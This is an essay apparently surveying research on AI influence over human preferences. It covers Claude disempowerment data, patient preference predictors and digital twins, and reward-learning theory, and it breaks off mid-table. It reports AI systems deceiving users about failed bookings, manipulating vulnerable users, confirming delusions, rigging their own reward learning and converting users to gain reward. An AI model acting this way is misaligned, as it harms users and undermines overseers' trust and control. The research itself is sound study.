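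*Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of people who wrote with an opinionated assistant, offers an explanation of how an assistant could change the views of people who are free to reject its suggestions. Participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant had chosen which ideas they saw, and they spent their attention reacting to its suggestions.

This is awkward for the view that a want is one's own if one endorses it. Suppose there are five good reasons for moving Mara's father into care and five good reasons against, and that she would find three of each convincing. If the assistant mentions only the reasons for the move, she will accept three of them and never see the three against it that would have convinced her. She has endorsed every reason she holds and rejected two others, so she may feel that she has been demanding. She can't discover the biased selection by examining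 her reasons one at a time. It could still show up under Christman's condition, but only if somebody told her which reasons she never saw.

Friends also choose what to mention, and that doesn't make every conversation a distortion. But Mara has several friends, who leave out different things. Guingrich and colleagues also cite cases in which people were more likely to seek out and act on a language model's suggestions than another person's, even an expert's. *Reactive Writers* says that its work isn't strictly causal and applies most clearly to assistants that push an opinion. An assistant that tries to be balanced will still leave things out, but its omissions won't always favor the same side.

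### Regret, and what people want

The study that comes closest to examining people's wants is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 1.5 million conversations that users had with Claude for their own purposes during one week in December 2025. The researchers examined whether an assistant might leave a person *disempowered*, meaning that they have false beliefs about the world, make value judgments that aren't authentically their own, or act against their own values. In the paper's example, someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant could convince her that the forest is scrubland, press her into judging that jobs matter more than trees when that isn't her own view, or write a public comment for her that misstates her position.

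On this definition, losing a skill is disempowering only if the person needs that skill to see what is going on, to sense what matters to her or to act on it. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who can no longer steer by the stars but has GPS. By the same reasoning, Mara's volition depends on whether she can still tell what she cares about, and little on whether she can still add up her own donations.

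Researchers can't tell a person's true values from a transcript, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. For example, a conversation had potential to distort value judgments if the user handed moral questions to Claude. The researchers graded each kind of potential from none to severe. A user who occasionally asks Claude's opinion on a question of values is a mild case, and one who says she trusts only its ethical guidance is a severe one.

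Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude confirmed delusions or made up information, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential to distort value judgments or actions was rarer, though each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. Moderate and severe cases together were much more common when decisions were personal. They occurred in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software, which accounted for about 40% of all conversations. Sharma and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort a user's picture of reality.

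There were signs of actual disempowerment in 0.018% of conversations, or roughly 270 in the sample, where a user appeared from the transcript to have acted against their own values. Many of these users had sent a partner, a relative or someone they were dating a message that Claude had drafted, and regretted it at once. The summaries, which paraphrase users to protect their privacy, include remarks such as "it wasn't me". As in Christman's account, these people felt that an action had come from outside them, and rejected it.

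In another 0.048% of conversations, users adopted a distorted belief that Claude had encouraged, such as a conspiracy theory, and some ended relationships or confronted people because of it. Most of these users expressed no regret and kept believing it. So although regret is good evidence when it occurs, its absence proves very little. Sharma and colleagues found no case in which a value judgment had clearly become distorted, but they warn against reading much into this because their method detects only harm that people notice and mention in the same conversation.

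One would expect people to miss changes in their value judgments, because they get no feedback on them. Someone who comes to care a little less about loyalty gets nothing like the strange reply she would get if she sent her sister a strange message.

Margondai and colleagues predict that this will get worse, ending in what they call *preference inversion*, where people experience their dependence on AI as something they prefer. They have not shown that this happens, but if it does, it would undermine any study that relied on regret, because people would report few regrets whether assistants had left their volition unharmed or harmed it completely.

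Sharma and colleagues found that users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were more favorable than average for conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. An AI that treated such ratings as endorsement would learn the most from the conversations where it should be most careful. But Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge that people may sometimes like to defer. A tired man who asks what to cook and is glad to get one answer instead of six, for example, hasn't lost any part of his will.

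Among conversations that users rated, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't say why. Claude changed during that year, but the people who left ratings, or how much they trusted Claude, may have changed too.

The method examines one conversation at a time, so it can miss patterns that span several. Mara has talked to her assistant about her father on most evenings for six weeks. In any one conversation she might just ask what it thinks, and be classed as a mild case or missed. The whole series would show her returning to the assistant for every step of one decision. A rate per conversation also doesn't show how many people are affected, because a few people may account for many of the worst conversations.

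The other is that Anthropic was studying its own product, Claude. Sharma and McCain work there, though two of their co-authors work elsewhere. The results are not especially flattering to Anthropic, which counts in the study's favour. But Claude models also screened, graded and summarised the conversations, and they might share Claude's sense of what a balanced reply looks like and so miss a slant that an outsider would notice. When people checked the grades, over 95% were within one level of the human grades on a four-level scale, which still allows a good deal of disagreement over whether a conversation was mild or moderate.

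### Evidence for thinning, substitution and duplication

Long-term studies measured things not closely related to what people want, and the studies that came closer to measuring people's opinions or wants were short.

| Study | Size | Time with the AI | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave | 1,372 people | Seven puzzles | Accepting right and wrong answers |
| *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* | 1,501 people | Three paragraphs | Editing an AI's version of one's opinion |
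| Jakesch and colleagues | 1,506 people | One post | Opinions in the post and in a survey afterwards |
| Sharma and colleagues | 1.5 million conversations | One conversation | Potential for distortion, and signs of regret |
| Kosmyna and colleagues | 54 people | A few essays | Brain activity, recall and sense of ownership |
| Budzyń and colleagues | 19 doctors | Several months | Growths found without AI |

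None of these studies asked people what they wanted after careful reflection, and none followed anyone's wants for months.

The evidence for *thinning*, where a person ends up with fewer worked-out views, is only indirect. Some people may lose skills when an AI does the work, but the studies that suggest this are small, disputed or correlational, and the record of calculators is reassuring. None of the studies measured how many views people had, and losing a skill, such as a doctor's ability to find growths, doesn't necessarily mean having fewer views.

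There is strong evidence that, over a few minutes, an assistant's view can replace the one a person would have formed (*substitution*). People accept wrong answers, sign paragraphs containing reasons that may not be theirs, and shift their stated attitudes towards an assistant's slant. But none of the experiments lasted long enough to check whether these effects persisted, as Guingrich and colleagues' last condition requires. Persistence matters because people change their survey answers for many reasons and often change them back.

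*Duplication*, where one model's influence turns up in many people and looks like agreement, is a property of groups, and none of these studies measured it. Shaw and Nave's first experiment gives a rough idea of its size. If everyone had copied the chatbot on every question, the average score would have been 100 points higher when it was right than when it was wrong. If everyone had ignored it, there would have been no difference. The actual difference was about 40 points, so the chatbot had a weight of about 0.4 in the group's results. At that weight, the million people in the toy calculation would be equivalent to about six independent people, down from 11. For questions about how to live, the weight could be lower because people have strong feelings about them, or higher because people can't check the answers.

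A better study would recruit people facing a real decision about values, such as how to care for a parent or what to do with an inheritance. The researchers would record each person's initial views, then randomly assign people to discuss the decision for six weeks with one company's assistant, another company's assistant, a person trained to listen and raise questions, or no assigned partner.

A year later, the researchers would ask everyone to spend two weeks without an assistant and then answer some more questions, each of which could tell us something different:

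- *Are there fewer views?* They could ask about a dozen related matters that had never come up and see how many people had an answer they could explain. If the assistant groups had fewer answers, that would suggest thinning.
- *Whose view is it?* They could compare people's final views with the leanings of the assistant they had used, and then show them a fair account of how their conversations had gone, including what the assistant had left out. People who then disowned their view would be evidence of substitution.
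- *Do people still differ?* They could measure how widely opinions were spread within each group. If users of one assistant ended up closer together than people who had talked to a human listener, without having better reasons, that would suggest duplication.

If opinions follow a bell curve and an assistant has a weight of 0.3, it roughly halves their variance, and the last comparison would usually detect this with only about 60 people in each group. At a weight of 0.1, each group would need about 700.

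This would still be a modest version of Yudkowsky's idealised experiment, covering perhaps the first of its fifty-one years. A one-year study could also miss dependence that takes four years to develop, as Mara's has. It would be hard to keep the group with no assistant from using one, because many of its members would ask one for advice at home.

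## Whether an accurate model of a person can speak for them

An AI that extrapolated Mara's volition would predict what she would say after decades of thought, and nobody could check the prediction by asking her. Hospitals face a smaller version of this problem when a patient can no longer decide and someone else must work out what she would have chosen. Researchers have measured how often relatives get this right, and some of them propose using a language model trained on the patient's own words to help.

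### Deciding as the patient would have decided

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes a 26-year-old woman, S, whose heart stops at home one morning. Doctors save her life, but her brain has gone too long without oxygen. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on tube feeding. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want the feeding to continue.

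Doctors and courts in many places follow *substituted judgment*, the rule that whoever decides for a patient should choose what the patient would choose if she could. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides the rule into a factual question, what the patient would decide in the circumstances, and a moral claim, that the right choice is the one she would make. A better predictor helps only with the factual question. A patient's husband could be sure what she would have chosen and still think that her parents' feelings should also count.

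Relatives are often wrong about what a patient would want. In 2006 Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler reviewed 16 studies of surrogates, the people who decide on a patient's behalf. The studies asked patients who could still answer what they would want in imagined situations, such as a coma after a stroke, and separately asked their surrogates to predict the answers. According to *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, the review covered 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 19,526 pairs of answers. Surrogates were wrong about a third of the time.

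Later writers sometimes understate how accurate surrogates are. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* claims that they are no more reliable than chance, but guessing at random on yes-or-no questions would be wrong half the time, and surrogates are wrong less often than that. A fairer criticism is that a stranger who knew only which answer most people give might do about as well as a husband or daughter. Research reviewed in *I Wish I Knew* suggests that discussing the patient's wishes beforehand makes surrogates less likely to say they don't know, but not much more accurate.

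### A model trained on the patient

In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a *patient preference predictor*. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains, researchers would survey many people about their wishes in medical situations and record traits such as age, religion and education. A statistical model could then use the answers of people like S to estimate what she would want. Critics objected that even a correct estimate would rest on facts about other people rather than S's own reasons.

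Earp and colleagues' *personalized* predictor, or P4, is meant to answer this objection. Its builders would take an existing language model and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller collection of text, in this case text by or about the patient. This could include emails, blog posts, medical records and transcripts of her conversations with doctors. Before falling ill, people could also answer questions about treatments or play a game that forced them to trade one value against another. Relatives could add what they know. The builders could train the model on the patient's medical records more times than on her shopping history, so that the records influenced it more.

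The model would predict which treatment S would want, how she would want others to make the decision, and how strong and certain these preferences were. It might predict that S, unlike most women of her age and background, would want the feeding to continue.

Earp and colleagues claim that relying on the P4 would respect S's autonomy better than relying on a prediction from survey data, because the P4's prediction would reflect her own reasons and values. They distinguish the view that a surrogate respects a patient by getting the right answer from the view that how the surrogate reaches the answer matters too. On one version of the second view, the surrogate should use only information that the patient would regard as suitably related to how she formed her preferences. The P4 does better than a survey by that standard, but this establishes only that the evidence is about S, not that she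 made the choice.

### Objections and replies

Some critics argue that a machine can't respect a patient's autonomy because it can't appreciate her reasons. Earp and colleagues reply that nobody asks this of relatives. If S had told her husband last month that she would refuse tube feeding, he could tell the doctors without understanding why, and they would be satisfied. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026), a later response to their critics, adds that the model could at least point to its evidence, such as an old email in which the patient said he would never want to live without being able to communicate.

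This is a good reply when S had already made a choice. Her husband would be reporting that choice, and it would still be hers even though he didn't understand it. But the P4 is most useful when she never made one, and then the comparison with her husband doesn't help.

The philosopher Jakob Thrane Mainz argues that patients may also care how others predict their wishes. A woman might not want anyone to infer her last wishes from her social media posts, even if the inference was correct. Earp and colleagues would let people refuse the predictor or exclude some of its sources. They also cite a finding that only 21.8% of patients still put family involvement first after learning that relatives often don't know what patients want. This suggests that many people care more about getting the right treatment than about who picks it, although the patients were weighing family involvement against accuracy,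 and didn't weigh either against choosing for themselves.

Another objection concerns what the model should predict. Suppose a patient needs a drip but has always refused needles because they terrify her. The philosopher Schwan asks whether the model should predict her refusal or the treatment that fits her values. Earp and colleagues choose her values, so that fear or weakness of will doesn't decide her treatment. This brings the P4 close to extrapolated volition, but it also makes the P4 harder to test. Researchers can compare a prediction with what a patient says, but if the model is supposed to depart from what she says whenever she is being irrational, a mismatch might be an error or an improvement.

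Families may also find the P4's answer hard to resist, as *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* (Blumenthal-Barby et al., 2024) points out. Language models tend to sound equally confident whether or not they have good evidence. Earp and colleagues sensibly want the P4 to state its uncertainty and humans to stay responsible for the decision, but an exhausted family may not look closely at a confidence interval.

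### What researchers have built so far

Nobody has yet finished and formally tested a P4 of the kind Earp and colleagues describe. The closest is a system by Starke and colleagues, two of whom had earlier criticised the proposal. In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), they used data on 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of older Europeans to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used demographic data, another used information likely to be in medical records, and a third added richer information about the person's preferences. The best accuracy was 70.6%, and all three did better than the participants' partners.

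That is encouraging for prediction but less helpful to the argument about autonomy, because the model that used only demographic data also beat the partners. The system also answered only one question, and it used machine learning but not a fine-tuned language model.

In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025) had 15 people in four workshops train a prototype to act as their own proxy in planning future care. They examined how people coped with the task and what features they asked for, so the study provides little evidence on whether such a proxy would be accurate. *Patient preference predictors revisited* notes that 18 years after the idea was first proposed, no hospital had adopted a preference predictor.

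### How well models imitate individuals

Much more evidence comes from *digital twins*, which are language models set up to answer as a particular person would. In 2024 a team at Stanford and elsewhere simulated about 1,000 people with "85% accuracy", meaning that the simulations matched people's survey answers 85% as often as the people matched their own answers two weeks later.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, have since revised that study using Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model. An AI interviewer talked to each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours, on topics from their childhood to their political views, and the participants also completed surveys. The model then predicted their answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a standard American survey of attitudes. The researchers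 removed from its input any questions that overlapped too closely with those 150.

The model picked a person's exact answer 72.8% of the time when it had the interview and the surveys, and 60.4% of the time when it had only demographic facts. Always guessing the most common answer would have been right 59.3% of the time. When people took the survey again after two weeks, they gave the same answer 79.5% of the time. So with the interview and the surveys, the model closed about two-thirds of the gap between always guessing the most common answer and matching people's own consistency.

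Earp and colleagues (2026) explain the 85% correctly, but then say that "something like 85% accuracy" would be much better than most human surrogates. The 85% is relative to how often people agree with themselves, while the surrogates' accuracy is a plain percentage. If people agree with themselves about 80% of the time, 85% of that is about 68%, which is close to what relatives score on medical scenarios. The survey and the medical scenarios also aren't equally hard, because survey questions often have more than two possible answers.

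*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports much less encouraging results from a large test. Each twin was a model given one person's answers to more than 500 questions. The twins and the people then answered questions in 19 new studies on subjects such as politics, privacy and luxury goods. Each twin was scored by how close its answers came to the person's, so a twin that answered 6 on a seven-point scale when the person answered 5 would score 0.833. The twins averaged 0.748, compared with 0.746 for a model given only demographic facts, 0.734 for one given no information about the person, and 0.629 for random answers. The twins were slightly better at telling people apart, but the correlation across people between a twin's answer and its human's was only 0.20, about as strong as the correlation between height and intelligence.

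| Predictor | Score | What counts as success | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relatives (*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*) | About two-thirds | Matching a patient's answer to an imagined scenario | Half, for a coin toss |
| Swiss model (*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*) | Up to 70.6% | Matching a stated wish about resuscitation | Partners, who did worse |
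| Simulations (Park and colleagues) | 72.8% | Choosing the person's exact survey answer | 79.5% for the person two weeks later |
| Twins (Peng and colleagues) | 0.748 | Coming close on a scale | 0.746 with demographic facts only |

Differences in the tasks probably explain part of the gap between the two studies of twins. Park and colleagues predicted general attitudes, which a long interview is likely to reveal, while Peng and colleagues asked about things their participants may never have considered. The newer model may also have helped. Park and colleagues checked whether their simulations merely gave the model's generic answer, as critics feared a P4 would. Simulations given only demographic facts did. They matched a generic simulation that knew nothing about the person 75% of the time and the actual person 61% of the time. Simulations given the interview and surveys matched the generic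 simulation 64% of the time and the person 73% of the time.

The extra information didn't help predict what participants did in games where they could keep money, share it or trust someone else with it. The simulations did no better than guessing the average choice. Two hours of talking about themselves may reveal a lot about people's opinions but rather little about what they do when acting on those opinions costs them money. This matters for an AI that tries to infer a person's volition, because people who sincerely say they are generous may differ in what they would give up.

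Park and colleagues' results also bear on the dilemma in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*. One way to put it is that if S wrote down what she wanted, her family can read it, and if she didn't, the model has nothing to go on. But the interviews directly stated the answer to only about one survey question in ten, and gave some basis for inferring it in about four in ten. So there can be a fair amount of useful evidence even without a clear statement, and a model could search thousands of emails for it more easily than a grieving husband could. For the other half of the questions, the model would have to fall back on what people in general tend to say.

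### Being right and having the authority to decide

People are inconsistent about medical wishes too. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which around 30% of patients changed their end-of-life preferences unpredictably, which limits how accurate any predictor could be. Suppose Mara says in March that she would want resuscitation and in April that she wouldn't. Doctors should follow her April answer because she is entitled to change her mind, whereas they would look for a fault in a model of her that switched answers. Even if a model became better than Mara at predicting what she will say next month, that wouldn't entitle it to answer for her.

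Whether this matters depends on whether Mara only needs to get what she wants or also needs to make the choice herself. A friend who correctly guesses her lunch order has given her what she wanted. But if an election official correctly predicted her vote and counted the prediction in place of a ballot, she would have a serious complaint, even though the totals would be the same. Similarly, a surgeon who is 99% sure that she would agree to an operation still has to ask her.

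S can't be asked, so a prediction is the best anyone can offer her. Substituted judgment therefore gives a good reason to act on predictions when a person can't make the choice, but much less reason to replace choices she could make. An extrapolating AI would be somewhere in between, because no one can consult the Mara who has thought for fifty more years, but the present Mara could object to what the AI proposes to do on that Mara's behalf.

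If correct prediction is enough, a sufficiently good model's output can stand for the patient's will, but if the patient must have made the choice, the output is only evidence of that will. The extended mind thesis doesn't straightforwardly support either position, because it depends more on how a person uses something than on how accurate it is. Twin Otto's notebook holds one of his beliefs even though the address in it is wrong. A model that a hospital trains after S's collapse has never played any part in her thinking, so it isn't part of her mind, however well it predicts her. If Mara had consulted a model of herself every day for years, a defender of the thesis might count it as part of her mind, but because of her habit of using it rather than its accuracy.

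People who see an assistant as a witness would see the P4 the same way. They would care a great deal about its track record, but would say that even a perfect witness to S's will isn't exercising it. On the view that a person's want is her own if she endorses it and came by it in the right way, S would have to accept the prediction as hers, including how the model reached it. She might not accept a guess based on her old posts, even if it were correct.

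Prediction is most useful on the view that a person's volition should be judged from how they were without the AI. The P4 is meant to predict what S preferred when she could last decide, just before her collapse, and QACI depends entirely on working out what Noor would have written. But a model that accurately imitates someone's recent writing could be misleading here. A twin trained on Mara's emails from the last four years would learn partly from sentences her assistant drafted.

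Ballantyne and Style, commenting on the P4, propose using it to fill in an advance directive while the person is well, so that she can correct and approve it. This might satisfy nearly everybody, since the prediction would be a draft and the choice would be hers. But I worry that people might not read the draft carefully. In the British study of AI-written opinions, participants left most of the paragraphs unchanged, even when the model had made up the reasons. People may take more care over how they want to die, but a patient working through forty well-phrased answers could easily approve some that she would have rejected had she written them herself.

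### A prediction about Mara and a decision with her assistant

Suppose that seven weeks ago a company built a model of Mara and kept its prediction in a sealed file. The model predicted that she would choose the care home for her father after talking things over. She has since discussed the decision with the assistant and is now leaning toward the care home.

The sealed prediction had no effect on Mara and could have turned out wrong, so it makes sense to ask how accurate it was. Her conversations with the assistant changed her, and she may have had no settled preference beforehand for them to match. For these, it makes more sense to ask how much she steered them, what the assistant left out, and whether she would stand by the result if she knew about the omissions. Unlike the file, Mara can also tell her father why she thinks he should move, hear his answer, and change her mind while he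 is still talking.

If Mara's own assistant had made the prediction and used it, the prediction would be harder to separate from her decision. The assistant might have predicted that she would settle on the care home and, to save her some distress, started each evening with the arguments it thought would convince her. She might have chosen the care home without this, but with those arguments put to her first, she would have done less of the deciding, and comparing her final choice with the prediction would not show that.

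## How an AI could avoid counting its own influence as human will

If an assistant opened each evening with the arguments it expected to convince Mara, it would later find her convinced. An AI that extrapolated humanity's volition would influence everyone in a similar way. It would work out what people want and change the world to suit them, and would then be dealing with people whose wants had formed in that changed world.

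If an AI bases its actions on what people will later value, its actions also influence those values. Yudkowsky feared in 2004 that this loop might become "an infinite recursion".

An AI could get out of the recursion by starting with a guess about what people want, acting on it, seeing how they respond, correcting the guess, and repeating until the corrections stop. That would give it a stable answer, but the answer might still contain much of the original guess.

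### A person and an AI that learn from each other

A toy model shows how much of the guess can remain. Its numbers are invented, and real people don't change their minds by fixed fractions.

Suppose Mara thinks that none of next year's donations should go abroad, while the extrapolating AI guesses that she would really want all of them to. Let h be the share she favours sending abroad, and a the share the AI thinks she would favour. They start at h₀ = 0 and a₀ = 1. In each round of conversation, Mara moves a fraction μ of the way towards the AI's view, and the AI moves a fraction η of the way towards hers:

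new h = h + μ(a − h)

new a = a + η(h − a)

Take μ = 0.1 and η = 0.4, so the AI learns from Mara four times as readily as she learns from it.

1. Each round multiplies the gap between them by 1 − μ − η, which here is 0.5. The gap halves every time, so they end up agreeing.
2. The quantity ηh + μa never changes. Mara's move adds ημ(a − h) to it, and the AI's move takes away exactly as much.
3. Once they agree on some value x, that quantity equals (η + μ)x. It started as ηh₀ + μa₀, so x = (ηh₀ + μa₀)/(η + μ).
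4. With these numbers, x = (0.4 × 0 + 0.1 × 1)/0.5 = 0.2.

| Round | Mara's view (h) | The AI's view (a) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.175 | 0.3 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.1875 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| End | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

After ten rounds, Mara's preference and the AI's estimate of it differ by about a thousandth. The AI now predicts her almost perfectly, and she would probably say that it understands her. But she originally wanted to send nothing abroad, and the whole 20% comes from the AI's opening guess.

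The final agreement doesn't show this, because they would also have settled at 20% if both had started there, or if Mara had started at 25% and the AI at zero. In that case the AI would have lowered her figure instead of raising it.

Weaker influence is no safer if the AI also learns proportionally more slowly, because where they settle depends only on the ratio of μ to η. With μ = 0.01 and η = 0.04, they still settle at 20%, but it takes more than 13 times as many rounds. An AI that learns very little from what she says, with μ = 0.1 and η = 0.01, brings her to 91%. Even an AI that adopts whatever she said last, with μ = 0.1 and η = 1, leaves her at 9%.

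The effect can also build up. Suppose the company replaces the AI every year with a new one that starts from the same guess. Mara settles on sending 20% of her money abroad after the first AI, 36% after the second and 49% after the third. By the fifth she wants to send two-thirds, even though each AI adjusted to her far more than she adjusted to it.

### When the AI gains by changing people

In the toy model, the AI has no incentive to influence Mara, but training can create one. A system that gets more reward when its users are pleased also gets more when they become easier to please.

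Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when developers train a model directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training, on ratings from users simulated by other language models. Within a few rounds it had learned several harmful habits. When a booking tool failed where the user couldn't see it, the model claimed the booking had gone through or tried to talk the user out of the trip. When a user wondered whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, it left out the drawbacks.

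In another experiment, the conversations resembled therapy and only some users rewarded bad behaviour. The researchers gave these users background details suggesting that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Even when they were only 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their destructive wishes, while giving everyone else reasonable advice. It thus learned to exploit the users who already relied on it most, and an average over all users would have hidden this.

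Williams and colleagues then tried to prevent this. Mixing safety examples into the training reduced the harmful behaviour only a little, although it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, but sometimes left behind a subtler kind of manipulation. A company can write a rule against steering users, but the model would have to keep following it through this sort of training, and the original model's good behaviour didn't last long.

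Williams and colleagues studied simulated users, which is the main reason for caution about their results. They acknowledge that one of their set-ups is unrealistic, because users who take the harmful step go on to have a good experience and rate the chatbot more highly. Real ratings still give some cause for concern, because Sharma and colleagues found that Claude's users rated conversations with a higher potential for disempowerment more favourably than average. An AI that extrapolates people's will should therefore give little weight to their approval of what it has done to them.

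### Learning that the AI can't steer

An AI that learns what people want while it is already acting can affect what it learns. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) worked out what it would take to rule this out. They examined when an AI can influence which reward function it ends up with. A reward function assigns a number to each course of events according to how good it is.

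Their example is a child who has to choose between banking and medicine. Banking is easier to succeed at, so the child would score 10 by the banker's reward function and only 1 by the doctor's. The child asks one parent which career is right, and treats the answer as final. How good a way of learning this is depends on the parents:

- *The parents always agree.* Asking either of them uncovers a fact that was already settled. Armstrong and colleagues call this *uninfluenceable*, because the right reward function depends only on what the world is like, and the child's actions can do no more than reveal it.
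- *The mother will certainly say banker and the father will certainly say doctor.* The child can choose the answer by choosing whom to ask. This process is *riggable*, because the reward function the child can expect to end up with depends on what the child does.
- *Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other.* Whomever the child asks, the odds are even, so no choice shifts the expected result and the process is *unriggable*. It isn't uninfluenceable, though, since when the parents happen to disagree, the choice of parent decides the career.

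Uninfluenceable learning has a simple formula. Let R be a reward function, w a way the world might be, and e everything the AI has done and seen so far. Then

P(R | e) = Σ P(R | w) × P(w | e),

where the sum runs over all the possible worlds. The AI's experience can change how likely it thinks each world is, but it can't change which reward function is right in a given world.

Making the learning process unriggable is not enough, as a chess example shows. A coin toss decides whether an AI plays white or black, and its goal is to win with that colour. Before the toss, the AI can press a switch that swaps the goals without swapping the pieces. Each goal still has an even chance, so the process is unriggable. But an AI that presses the switch has to make its own side lose, which is much easier than winning.

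Riggable learning produces odder behaviour. Suppose asking the mother loses the child a point whichever career is right. The child will still ask her, because 9 points as a banker beats 1 as a doctor. Armstrong and colleagues also ran small simulations in which an agent walks around a grid and can ask either parent. In one, the agent knew that both parents would say "doctor", so it avoided asking, stayed officially undecided, and went for the money. It scored 4.9 by its own measure and −0.1 by the correct one.

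An AI serving Mara could do the same. Suppose she favours keeping her father at home when she is rested on a Sunday morning, but favours the care home late on a Thursday night. If the care home is easier to arrange and the AI acts on her first answer, it has an incentive to ask on Thursday. If it suspects she would choose the harder option, it has an incentive not to ask at all.

Armstrong and colleagues also describe a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. An AI told to pursue whatever goal somebody will write in an envelope in an hour's time can write the goal itself. If it is told instead to pursue the goal that somebody would have written if nobody had switched it on, it can still put its own note in the envelope, but the note gives it no evidence about what would otherwise have been there. Snapshots, PreDCA and QACI all get much the same protection by relying on something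 the AI's actions can't affect. In the toy model, an AI that learned this way would keep estimating Mara's starting view as zero however far her view moved.

This approach requires people to settle a great deal beforehand. They must define "asking" and "a parent" exactly, and choose which imagined course of events supplies the answer. In the grid simulations, the researchers' default was for the agent to walk straight to the mother, so her answer was correct by definition. Armstrong and colleagues also conclude that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable. That is a difficulty for CEV, which lets people replace the whole procedure. A possible compromise would be to accept only revisions that people would have made without the AI's involvement, but the AI would then ignore the complaints people actually make about it.

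### No credit for changing people

Another approach lets people's wants change but stops the AI from gaining by it. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to say what would be good for it and easy to harm it by deliberately influencing it. One example is a person's political beliefs. They would remove the AI's reason to influence those beliefs, which avoids having to write down which beliefs people ought to have.

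Let d be what the AI does, d₀ some default such as doing nothing, and Z(d) the preferences people have as a result of d. An ordinary AI picks the d that maximizes U(d, Z(d)), where U scores how well things turn out by its objective, so making people easier to satisfy raises an action's score. A *path-specific objective* uses U(d, Z(d₀)) instead. It still counts the action's other effects, but scores them by the preferences people would have had under the default. Persuading Mara to love foreign charities would then not raise the AI's score, because the objective would score the donations by the preferences she would have had without the persuasion.

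Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent walking to an ice cream before it melts. The long way gives a reward of 1 and the short way gives 10, but somebody is standing on the short way, next to a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the water and gets the 10. An agent with a path-specific objective takes the long way, because it calculates its reward as if the person would stay on the path whatever it did. If the person falls in for some other reason, it takes the short way.

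That flexibility is mostly an advantage, but it is a weakness when reading someone's volition. When Farquhar and colleagues made the agent act at random a tenth of the time, it sometimes knocked the person in by accident and then used the path it had cleared. An AI might likewise shift Mara's view without meaning to and then take the new view as given. Path-specific objectives remove the motive to shift her view, but the toy model never had that motive, so Mara would still end up at 20%.

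A simulation of a system that recommends articles gave a similar result. The simulated users become more interested in whatever the system shows them. With path-specific objectives, their tastes still drifted, but more slowly, and the recommendations were about as accurate. Even completely random recommendations caused some drift. An accurate recommender caused more because it kept showing people the same topics.

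The method is safe only if the delicate part of the world is *stable*, meaning that unintended influence on it is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to a puzzle box that comes apart if you press the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people think for themselves and others influence them in many directions. This is less reassuring if much of that influence comes from one model talking to millions of people.

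The method is also hard to apply. No experiment can measure how much of an outcome came about through changes in people's preferences, except for effects one step ahead, so the designers need a simulation or strong assumptions. They must also choose a default for how people's preferences develop. They could model how preferences would develop under some trusted policy, guess at the usual trend, or hold preferences fixed at their starting values, which is again a snapshot.

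### Whose judgement counts when wants change

If people's wants change, an AI still has to choose which version of those wants to judge its actions by. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, studied this choice with a model in which the reward function depends on the person's state of mind, which the AI's actions can alter.

In an example from Carroll and colleagues, an AI can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a believer who rates each further exposure at +100. If the AI adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, three exposures total +100, so it converts him and keeps going. The original Bob would want the AI never to do this, while the converted Bob would want it always to. No course of action is best by the standards of both, and Carroll and colleagues call such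 cases *normatively ambiguous*.

They compared eight rules for choosing the judge and found a weakness in each.

| Rule | Who judges the AI's actions | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as they are at each moment | The AI gains by converting Bob |
| Final reward | The person as they end up | Any influence is fine if the person is content afterwards |
| Initial reward | The person as they were at the start | People can't outgrow their old wants |
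| Natural shifts reward | The people they would have become without the AI | The AI can't help them become better than that |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, as long as their wants develop exactly as they would without the AI | There may be almost nothing the AI is allowed to do |
| Myopic reward | The person now, with no thought for later | Clickbait still pays, because it works at once |
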